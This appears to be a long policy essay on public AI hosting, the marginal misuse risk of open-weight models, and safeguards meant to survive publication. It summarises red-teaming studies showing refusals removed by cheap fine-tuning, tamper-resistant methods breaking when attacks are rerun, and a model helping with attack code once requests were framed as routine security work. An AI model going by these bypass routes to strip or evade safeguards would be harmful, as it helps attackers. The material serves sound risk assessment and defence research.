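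### What changes when a public body is the host

Unlike a publisher of weights, a host keeps control of its model. If a user finds a prompt that gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the host may notice the exchange, block the trick for everyone the same day and close the user's account. The host can also withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than its developers thought.

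These controls prevent little misuse if the public body also publishes the weights. Anyone the Public AI service bans can download Apertus and run it elsewhere. For its controls to work, a public body would have to keep the weights private, but then its users would depend on it as completely as Anthropic's customers depend on Anthropic.

The three proposals mostly avoid this choice. Sitaraman and Pascal explicitly set aside the debate over open and closed models. Sieker and colleagues want public developers to release weights under open licences, which protects users from the host but gives up control over misuse. Losing that control matters little with a model like Apertus, because stronger open-weight models are already available. It would matter much more if a public body built the near-frontier model that they want.

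### A government that refuses its critics

A small newspaper might use a free government AI service to search public contracts. If it then publishes an article about corruption, the ministry could close its account for an unspecified breach of the rules.

If a public host cuts off a newspaper, the damage depends on what else the newspaper can use, just as when a company cuts off a customer. If a private host offers the same model cheaply, the newspaper loses little beyond the trouble of moving. A public option is therefore much safer for critics as long as private services survive alongside it. Governments could undermine that safety by offering so much free service that private hosts go out of business.

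A less obvious way to punish critics is to give them slower or worse answers. The government could also change the model for everybody, so that it avoids questions about corruption. Published weights help expose this because an outsider can put the same questions to the official service and to an independent copy, with the same settings, and look for consistent differences. The test works only if the government has published the version it claims to be running. It also wouldn't reveal bias that the developers trained into the model from the start, since both copies would share it. Finding that bias would require the training data or comparisons with other models.

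### A government that reads the queries

Monitoring users' queries to catch someone planning a poisoning also reveals what journalists are investigating and which illnesses patients fear they have. Users who suspect that officials are reading their queries may stop asking, even if nobody is reading them.

Sitaraman and Pascal concede that the American government has a poor record on privacy, including surveillance of civil rights leaders and bulk data collection. They want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI, and argue that a public service is at least democratically accountable, unlike a company. This is reassuring where courts and the legislature can stop an intelligence agency, but it offers little to people in other countries.

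Private hosting only partly protects users from government access to their records. Sitaraman and Pascal note that big technology companies comply with the conditions of foreign governments, including authoritarian ones, and many states can order a company to hand over its records. But a government that hosts the model can access the records without requesting them, while a private company may object to a request or tell the customer, and may have kept less than the government wants.

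Checking users' identities makes the problem worse. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest that cloud companies could be required to "know their customers", as banks are. That would make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. On a public service, it would also give the state a record of what each person had asked.

### Protections for users

An independent board could run the service to limit ministers' control over it. The Public AI Network cites the BBC as an example of a public technology institution with a mission other than profit. The BBC has a good deal of editorial independence, but the British government still chooses its chair and sets the licence fee that pays for most of its work. An AI service would be at least as exposed to government pressure, since it would need expensive new chips every few years.

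A legal right of access would help the newspaper more directly. Sitaraman and Narechania propose that private cloud providers serve everyone on the same terms at published prices, and lawmakers could bind a public host to the same rule. The ministry would then have to name the breach and defend its decision in court. Because an election may be over before the court rules, the newspaper should keep its access during the appeal unless the host can show an urgent danger.

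Garrido-Merchán takes some less drastic rules from Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. In the lasting arrangements that Ostrom studied, monitors answered to the users, and people who broke the rules faced penalties that grew with the seriousness of the offence. They could dispute these penalties quickly and cheaply. On an AI service, a suspicious request might first lead to a warning or a temporary limit, and a panel that includes users could hear complaints. Users could also have a say in changing the rules.

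Limits on logging protect privacy but make some misuse harder to detect. The host could have software scan each request, delete the harmless ones at once and require a warrant before an official reads the rest. But a single question about growing bacteria is usually innocent, and only a series of questions over several weeks may reveal a plan to cause harm. A host that deletes everything within a day will miss some of these plans. How much the host should keep depends largely on how dangerous the model is, so a service that runs Apertus can delete far more than one that runs a frontier model.

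All these rules work only if the government obeys them. Having several independent hosts protects users even if it doesn't, especially if some hosts are abroad and all accept requests in the same format, so that a user can switch in minutes. Sieker and colleagues report that the Mozilla Foundation favoured a mixed system of this kind, in which neither big technology companies nor national governments could decide AI's future alone. Users who run a model on their own machines, such as a newspaper, are safer still, because no host can read their queries or close their accounts. Hack Apertus, a series of programming events that began in October 2026, asks teams to produce reusable designs, including some for machines with no network connection.

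### A "CERN for AI"

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, lets many countries share equipment that few could afford alone. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to share computing, data and researchers in the same way. *Public AI*, a short article on the OECD's website that sets out the Bertelsmann argument, favours broadly this kind of cooperation over "sovereign AI" because most national efforts can't compete at the frontier. The Public AI Network adds that, with common standards, countries too poor to build their own systems could use the results.

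Suppose ten countries can each afford one training run the size of Apertus, which used about a third of the computation of the largest Chinese run. If they pooled their budgets, they could train one model with 6 × 10^25 calculations, about three times as many as the Chinese run. The joint model would probably be far better than any they could train separately, but one organisation would decide what it refuses and who may use it.

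Sharing control among several governments would make some abuses harder. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, although richer members pay more. In an AI laboratory with 20 members and majority voting, a government that wanted to cut off its critics' access would need ten others to agree. But it could still block the service at home. The country hosting the computers could seize them or cut off their power, and the United States could refuse to export the next generation of chips. Members that funded most of the budget might also demand more than one vote each.

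CERN had an easier task in one respect, because a physics result is just as valuable to one member when the others have it too. A frontier model could give a commercial or military advantage to whoever has it first, so members of a joint AI project would have a reason to take a copy of the weights and leave, or to keep their best researchers at home.

If the laboratory published its weights, every member could run the model on its own machines, and so could people in countries that had never joined. The laboratory's only remaining power would be to decide what to train next. Pooling does most to spread control when the weights are published. A network of national centres that shared data and weights could spread control further, but with less computing power for each model.

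A CERN for AI might build a model too dangerous to publish. Sitaraman and Pascal think public employees in a closed, classified facility should be the first to deal with an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity. They argue that a government has less reason than a company to release such a system early, and more experience guarding dangerous materials. An international laboratory could do the same job, and its members could watch one another. But everyone else would depend on its decisions, and secrecy would make those decisions hard to challenge. If it kept such a model secret, the laboratory would be another centre of control, though probably with better checks than a single company or state.

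## How much misuse a release adds

Whether a model is too dangerous to publish depends on what people could do with its weights that they can't already do some other way. Researchers have found this hard to measure, and some of their best evidence comes from closed models or outdated ones.

### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can monitor its users, ban them, correct a weakness for everyone or withdraw the model, just as a public host can. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer loses all these powers over any downloaded copy. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that download sites can still stop offering a model and that hosting companies could help to monitor its use. But neither measure affects copies already on private machines, so a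 criminal can keep using an old version after the developer publishes a safer one.

Anyone with the weights can also cheaply remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. Toh and Jain cite researchers who did so with a 70-billion-weight Llama model for less than $200 worth of computing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes evidence that even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safeguards without anyone noticing. Safety tests on the original model therefore give little assurance about modified copies.

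OpenAI told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to catch several state-linked hacking groups using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and disrupt their work. It said it couldn't have done this if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quotes this example but adds that the hackers had chosen closed models, and that others might do the same even when open ones are available.

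The safeguards on closed models can fail too. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. In that case, though, the developer can detect and block the method.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Marginal risk, the harm that a release adds, is the difference between two amounts of harm:

marginal risk = H(with the release) − H(without it).

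How much misuse a release adds depends on what criminals already have. Suppose that fraudsters with only a search engine would succeed 100 times a year. Closed models raise this to 130, the open models already published raise it to 145, and a new open model would raise it to 150. The new model would add 5 frauds a year to what the existing models allow, while all the models together would add 50 to what search engines alone allow. A critic might quote the 50 and the developer the 5, and both figures would be correct.

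Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step assessment, based on methods from computer security, that makes people state what they are comparing. One of their examples is sexual imagery made by altering pictures of a real person without consent.

1. *Identify the threat.* The offenders are mostly individuals, some of them active in online groups, who alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
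2. *Estimate the existing risk.* People made such images with Photoshop long before open AI models existed. A bot on the messaging service Telegram, which used older machine-learning techniques, produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. *List the existing defences.* Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known ones. The software itself has already spread too widely to control.
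4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. Once someone shares the result, others can use it without much skill. Developers of closed image models can block such requests, but users of open ones can easily get round any restrictions.
5. *Ask how easily society could defend itself.* Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically withdraw them. Websites and police can still act against models made specifically for abuse and against the images, though less effectively on anonymous or encrypted services.
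6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Even if future models have strong protections, people will go on misusing the ones already published.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here. They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and they knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open model. They made that judgment in early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools.

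The team also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six left at least one step incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger, though their conclusions could still be correct. The framework doesn't weigh harms against benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### The US government's finding in 2024

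President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department for a report on open weights. NTIA, part of the department, considered three policies: restricting publication, monitoring the models and preparing to act, and simply accepting or promoting openness. NTIA (2024) chose monitoring and advised against restricting the models available at the time.

The recommendation rested largely on a lack of evidence. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict model performance perfectly. NTIA also conceded that its report offered little insight into future models, and that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after models with dangerous abilities had been released.

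NTIA's advice concerned the models of mid-2024, and it did not find that open weights were safe. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The report is still useful for understanding the problem, but it isn't enough to decide whether a government should allow a model like Kimi K3 to be published.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of chip time, but who could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers produced a version that almost never refused a request. They also used OpenAI's own training system to make copies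 as good as possible at biology and at cybersecurity.

In biology, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. Human experts were still better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

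OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

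The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same extra training, which an attacker could have done. Other weaknesses of the study could make the danger look smaller than it was. The training sets were small, the software tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. OpenAI also had a conflict of interest because it was judging a model it was preparing to release, though SecureBio's involvement reduces that concern a little.

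The study can't show much about later models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at the same pace.

### Novices in a laboratory

Tests on a computer can't show whether a model helps anyone do physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

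The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

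So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completion. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, almost three times the share that did.

The trial also can't show what AI does for a trained biologist, who would be better at spotting a wrong answer. It provided a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it split the work into separate tasks.

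The models in the trial were closed, but the team used them without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen for dangerous content, so they are a reasonable stand-in for open models of similar ability. On Epoch AI's general index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 of April 2026 scored about the same as GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks. The trial may give a rough idea of what open models could do for novices in early 2026, if ability in biology kept pace with general ability. It is a much weaker guide to models released later that year.

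### Tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 followed two weeks later. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026 after a two-week delay for more safety testing. Anthropic and the AI security firm Irregular each tested that model.

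| Model | Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 10 tasks that involved writing attacks on known software flaws | Never refused |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | Complete attack on a simulated company network | 1 success in 10 attempts; 7 in 10 for the best closed model |
| GLM-5.3 | The Straits Times, on Irregular's tests | 13 attacks with several stages | Completed 3 at least once; never refused |
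| GLM-5.3 | The Straits Times, on Anthropic's tests | Writing working attacks on software flaws | Succeeded in 12% of attempts; 14% for Anthropic's Mythos |

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it helped when the task looked like ordinary security work, and an attacker can usually describe a task that way. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't score whether the answers were correct, so the biology result shows weak refusals but doesn't establish whether the answers were useful.

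These tests probably make misuse look harder than it is in one respect, because CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place and someone who runs the model privately can remove them. But the simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route the designers had deliberately left open. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

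The marginal risk depends on what attackers could use instead. The closed models that did better were running without their safeguards, which an ordinary criminal can't switch off. For someone who couldn't get around those safeguards, Kimi K3 may have been the best tool available. The agencies published their results on 23 July, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot released the weights afterwards.

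The harm a model does also depends on how many people use it. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss in the month after release, according to CAISI.

### Documented harm

Abusive imagery is the clearest case of harm from open models. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited vast amounts of altered sexual imagery and several incidents with identifiable victims. They also warned that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse might overwhelm the police. Some offenders would have used older tools instead, so not every image counts towards marginal risk. The harm comes from image models, many of them small enough to run on a phone, so keeping a large language model like Kimi K3 private would do little to reduce it.

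The evidence on cybercrime is newer and harder to interpret. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson reported. So criminals now use open models in real attacks, but this doesn't show how many of those attacks would have failed without them. The hackers might instead have used a closed model, as the groups that OpenAI caught did, or done the work by hand.

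The known cases probably understate the misuse of open models relative to closed ones. The provider of a closed model can search its records and report any misuse it finds. Someone who runs published weights on a private machine leaves no records with the developer, so investigators have to find traces of the model in the attack.

Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating this as proof of safety. Their caution seems right, since the models available until then were much weaker than Kimi K3, and a rare disaster might not happen for years even if its risk had risen.

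### Small additions that pile up

Suppose each new open model raises the risk of some crime by 5% from its level after the previous release. After ten releases, the risk would be 63% higher than it was originally (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though each developer could truthfully say that its model added very little. After fifteen releases, the risk would have more than doubled.

Wallace and colleagues end the gpt-oss study by advising developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could raise risk to a dangerous level even if no single release adds much.

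Whether a rule would catch this depends on the baseline. If a government forbids any release that raises the risk by more than 10% over the previous release, all ten models pass. If it measures the 10% from a fixed starting point, the second model fails, since two 5% increases compound to 10.25%. However, using a fixed starting point means holding a new model responsible for harm that older models would cause anyway.

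A 5% increase is also far too small to detect in a trial. In the laboratory study, 6.6% of the people without AI completed the core tasks. Raising that by 5% would give 6.93%. Researchers would need about 90,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80. A developer who reports no measurable increase in risk may be honest, but would probably get the same result even if every release increased the risk slightly.

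The figure of 63% assumes that the increases multiply and that nothing offsets them. Better defences could bring the total down again.

### When an equivalent already exists

Developers can reasonably reply that if criminals can already download a model that is just as useful to them, refusing to publish another prevents almost no harm and deprives everyone else of the benefits. This holds even when accumulated releases have made the total risk high. In the example, the first nine releases have already raised the risk by 55%, and refusing the tenth would prevent only a further 5% increase.

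The reply fails for the first open model to cross a threshold of dangerous capability. If no open model can yet guide a novice through making a biological weapon, criminals have no substitute for the first one that can. Withholding that model prevents harm until someone else publishes a similar one.

Kimi K3 may be a mild example of a release that adds to misuse. UK AISI and CAISI report that four publicly released models, all closed, had completed the simulated network attack before K3 did. If Moonshot had kept K3 private, attackers might have had to wait for an open model with that ability. The wait might have been short, because GLM-5.3 came out the following month and the US standards institute NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far. A delay of a few weeks achieves little unless defenders use it to repair their systems.

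The alternative also has to be equivalent for someone who wants to misuse it. A closed model with the same abilities doesn't qualify if its provider monitors requests and bans people, and neither does an open model that needs much more expensive hardware. Running Kimi K3 takes 64 chips in practice, so an equally capable model that fitted on one chip would put the same abilities within reach of many more people.

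Developers also sometimes justify a release by citing equivalent models that don't exist yet. Each of three companies might publish a dangerous model because it expects the other two to do so within months. All three could be right about the others, and the public would still be worse off than if they had all held back. No company can prevent this alone, but an agreement or law binding all three could.

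It is hard to tell in advance which model will be the first to cross a threshold, and Özcan and colleagues warn that people may find out only after someone has misused the model. OpenAI's procedure for gpt-oss deals with part of this problem. Before publishing, the company asked both whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" level and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A developer that asked only the second question could approve a series of small advances that together reached the "High" level and passed it.

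## Safeguards that survive publication

A developer could still publish a model with dangerous abilities if people who had the weights couldn't use those abilities. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls a safeguard durable if changing the weights can't remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. Only the second is realistic. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only make misuse harder.

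The filters that companies put around their hosted models don't survive publication, because anyone who runs the weights privately can leave the filters out. Ordinary refusals don't survive either, because cheap fine-tuning removes them.

### What a fair test requires

Qi and colleagues compare the durability of a model's safeguards to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but a thief with a whole night might still get in. A claim that a model's safeguards are durable should likewise specify how much data and computing time the attacker has, and which ways of changing the model the attacker can use.

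Testers also need to attack several times, because the result of fine-tuning depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training examples. If a single attempt has a 20% chance of breaking a safeguard, a developer who tries once will probably see it hold, but an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of breaking it (1 − 0.8^5).

The test must also check that the model is still useful, because a model that can no longer write a coherent sentence will fail an exam on viruses. The same check matters after an attack, since an attacker who recovers the dangerous knowledge but destroys the model's other abilities hasn't gained much.

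### Training a model to resist change

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues tried to protect a model that had already learned dangerous material. Their method, TAR, first scrambles the model's internal processing of that material. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the scrambling survives them. They reported that TAR withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 different attacks, where each step adjusts the weights once after the model processes a small batch of examples.

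Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, repeated some of these attacks on the published TAR model with the original code. Changing only the random element in the fine-tuning made the safeguard fail in some runs. They found the same problem with an earlier method, RepNoise. In some settings, the worst of five runs left the protected model almost as likely to answer harmful questions as the unprotected one. They don't dismiss either method, since both may still make attacks harder, but the original tests made both look stronger than they were.

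The same thing has happened to many other methods. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while the best safeguards tested by other teams failed after several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Adding safeguards to a finished model probably hides most of the targeted knowledge without erasing it, so an attacker only has to recover it.

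*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) offers a common benchmark for comparing how well safeguards withstand fine-tuning and other tampering. But resistance to fine-tuning isn't enough by itself. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may find it easier to get around its safeguards without changing the weights.

### Leaving dangerous material out

If hiding knowledge in a model doesn't work, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch.

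Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had generated from about 24,000 papers on the subject. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further review. In the second stage, a small model classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. For some models, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged, including many harmless ones. The models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

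The team then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. The models still did poorly on questions about the subject. The filtering also remained as effective as before when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous material.

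Each attack used 300 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two chips. At the rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that comes to $85, too little to stop anyone. O'Brien and colleagues think the data might be a barrier, since gathering good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. If they are right, filtering would be a serious obstacle for an amateur but a minor one for a government.

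Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions written for the test when given a passage containing the answer to each. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

It is debatable how much this failure matters. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the passage could simply read it, so the model adds little. That is less convincing if the passage comes from a technical paper that a novice couldn't follow without help. But experts are better than novices at finding the right paper, and Casper and colleagues suspect that a model trained on a subject would also search better than one that wasn't. They know of no direct test of this in large models. The weakness is also useful, because a vaccine researcher can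 give a filtered model the papers it needs.

A bigger worry is that the experiment was small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as these models, which couldn't compete even with others of their own size. The team also measured knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions, which are a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon. On the original version of the main test, always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46%, so the team removed questions that other models could guess. Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere too. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, though developers disclose so little about their filters that it is hard to know why.

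O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often made the filtered models better at the test questions.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

A developer may want to sell a model with dangerous knowledge to vetted laboratories and keep that knowledge out of the version that everyone can download. With filtering, this requires two training runs. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to produce both versions from a single run. The work comes from the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic.

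Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the main weights and the virology modules work together to predict the next token. On this data, the training process always updates the virology modules but only sometimes updates the main weights, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the modules. During ordinary training, the process occasionally switches on a random module so that the main model learns to work with or without it. Before publication, the developer deletes the modules for the sensitive subjects, so nobody who downloads the model can switch them back on.

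Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With a subject's modules deleted, the model predicted text on that subject about as badly as one trained on filtered data, and was about as hard to retrain. Each of the four sets of modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 possible combinations.

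GRAM did better than filtering when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels marking sensitive texts. This matters because any real filter will miss some documents. The team measured the remaining knowledge by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted the sensitive text equally well. That point was 85% of the way through training for the filtered model and 60% for GRAM. They suspect that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

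The durability test was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The attackers had about half a million tokens, roughly a 600th as many, and Roland and colleagues expect that more tokens would restore some of the knowledge even in filtered models. GRAM probably also shares filtering's other weakness, which is that a user could put the missing information in the prompt.

The results held as the models grew to 5 billion weights, and the larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject. But Roland and colleagues warn that the larger models still did better on that subject than the smaller ones. A big enough model might therefore be dangerous even with the modules deleted. The team also doesn't know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

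A simpler method may be enough for a developer who wants only one public version and one restricted version. Roland and colleagues also trained a model on filtered data, then trained a small, detachable add-on for each sensitive subject. When all the labels were correct, this worked about as well as GRAM. The developer could publish the base model and keep the add-ons private.

Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its products and is "not sure it ever will". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless mentioned this research in a July 2026 statement for the company as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. He wanted tests before release to determine whether developers can reduce the risk enough.

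### Biology is easier than hacking

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, as in parts of biology. Someone who wants a model to help with a particular virus needs details most people never use, so a developer can remove them without making the model worse at writing letters or checking contracts. This mainly hurts researchers who need the same details for good purposes.

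Hacking depends much more on general skill. A model has to understand what a program does, whether it is finding a flaw or repairing one. A developer could remove every document about attacks and still have a model that reads and writes code well. GRAM's cybersecurity result doesn't settle the matter, because the team took its cybersecurity texts from research papers and left ordinary code in the main training data. A model that predicts those papers badly may still be able to break into a computer.

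Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to cyber defence. Roland and colleagues add that where the two overlap substantially, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly.

Filtering training data does little to prevent a model from producing abuse or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose developers had filtered out toxic text and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suggest that neither abuse nor compliance requires precise knowledge. Filtering is also a weak defence against sexual imagery of real people, because the pictures an offender would need to retrain a model are easy to find.

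### Before and after the weights go out

A developer can also publish in stages, first offering the model on its own servers and releasing the weights later. Moonshot in effect did this with Kimi K3, which was available as a service for 11 days before the planned release of the weights. While the model is only on its servers, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, add protections or cancel the release. Casper and colleagues note that the developer could also let customers fine-tune the hosted model to see how they change it. But a criminal who knows the developer is watching can wait for the weights.

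Some proposals would make the intermediate stage last longer. A developer could publish most of the model and keep a few layers on its own servers, but this slows the model down. Attackers can also easily reconstruct small missing parts, at least in the small models researchers have tested. Encrypting the weights so that people can use them without reading them works only for models with tens of millions of weights. Locking a model to approved chips would require special hardware.

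Developers can build a watermark into a model's weights to help investigators identify the model and trace its descendants after publication, but common changes such as fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model can make the watermark undetectable. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to see whether one came from the other. A single comparison takes little compute, but checking every model on Hugging Face against one suspected original would take at least 3 million comparisons. The method also works poorly on models that have several parents or that learned from another model's outputs. Even a perfect watermark would only help explain an attack afterwards, and only if investigators obtained the model.

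Websites that distribute models can agree to remove dangerous copies, which may put off casual users, but enforcement has been poor so far. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that Hugging Face has thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed, and that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared. Casper and colleagues say that sites like this struggle to identify models that break their rules, partly because testing so many is expensive.

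Agreements with hosts, the companies that run models for customers, are a more promising safeguard for very large models. Few criminals have the 64 chips that Kimi K3 needs in practice, so most would have to rent chips or use a host. Moonshot's licence already requires large hosts to sign an agreement, which could oblige them to screen requests and close suspicious accounts. Such terms would do nothing about hosts that ignore the licence, or about models small enough to run on a laptop.

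### Why few developers bother

Casper and colleagues checked what the developers of ten of 2025's most downloaded language models had reported by October of that year. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in a few sentences. Only OpenAI reported attacking its own model by fine-tuning it before release. None mentioned training against tampering, publishing in stages or tracing copies. Some may have done these things without reporting them.

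Developers have little incentive to build durable safeguards. They pay for the filtering and the tests, and risk a less capable model, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never use it. Attackers can also choose the least protected model. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable safety tests. A durable safeguard therefore prevents much misuse only if every open model with the dangerous ability has one, or if the protected model is well ahead of the others.

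## Whether wide access makes society safer

Some misuse might be acceptable if spreading powerful AI made society as a whole safer. Wide access will put it in the hands of some criminals, but limiting it to a few holders could let one company or government do great harm before anyone else had the means to resist. In July 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about which danger is worse.

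### The exchange of July 2026

Kimi K3's launch on 16 July unsettled American AI companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories over distillation. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and many others published a letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

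The signatories concede that publishing weights carries risks, but they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to detect attacks and rehearse their response. They also call a small number of closed models "single points of failure", because a fault or break-in at one company could affect everyone who depends on it. That worry is fair, but a very popular open model has a similar weakness, because every copy shares the same flaws and no company can repair them all at once.

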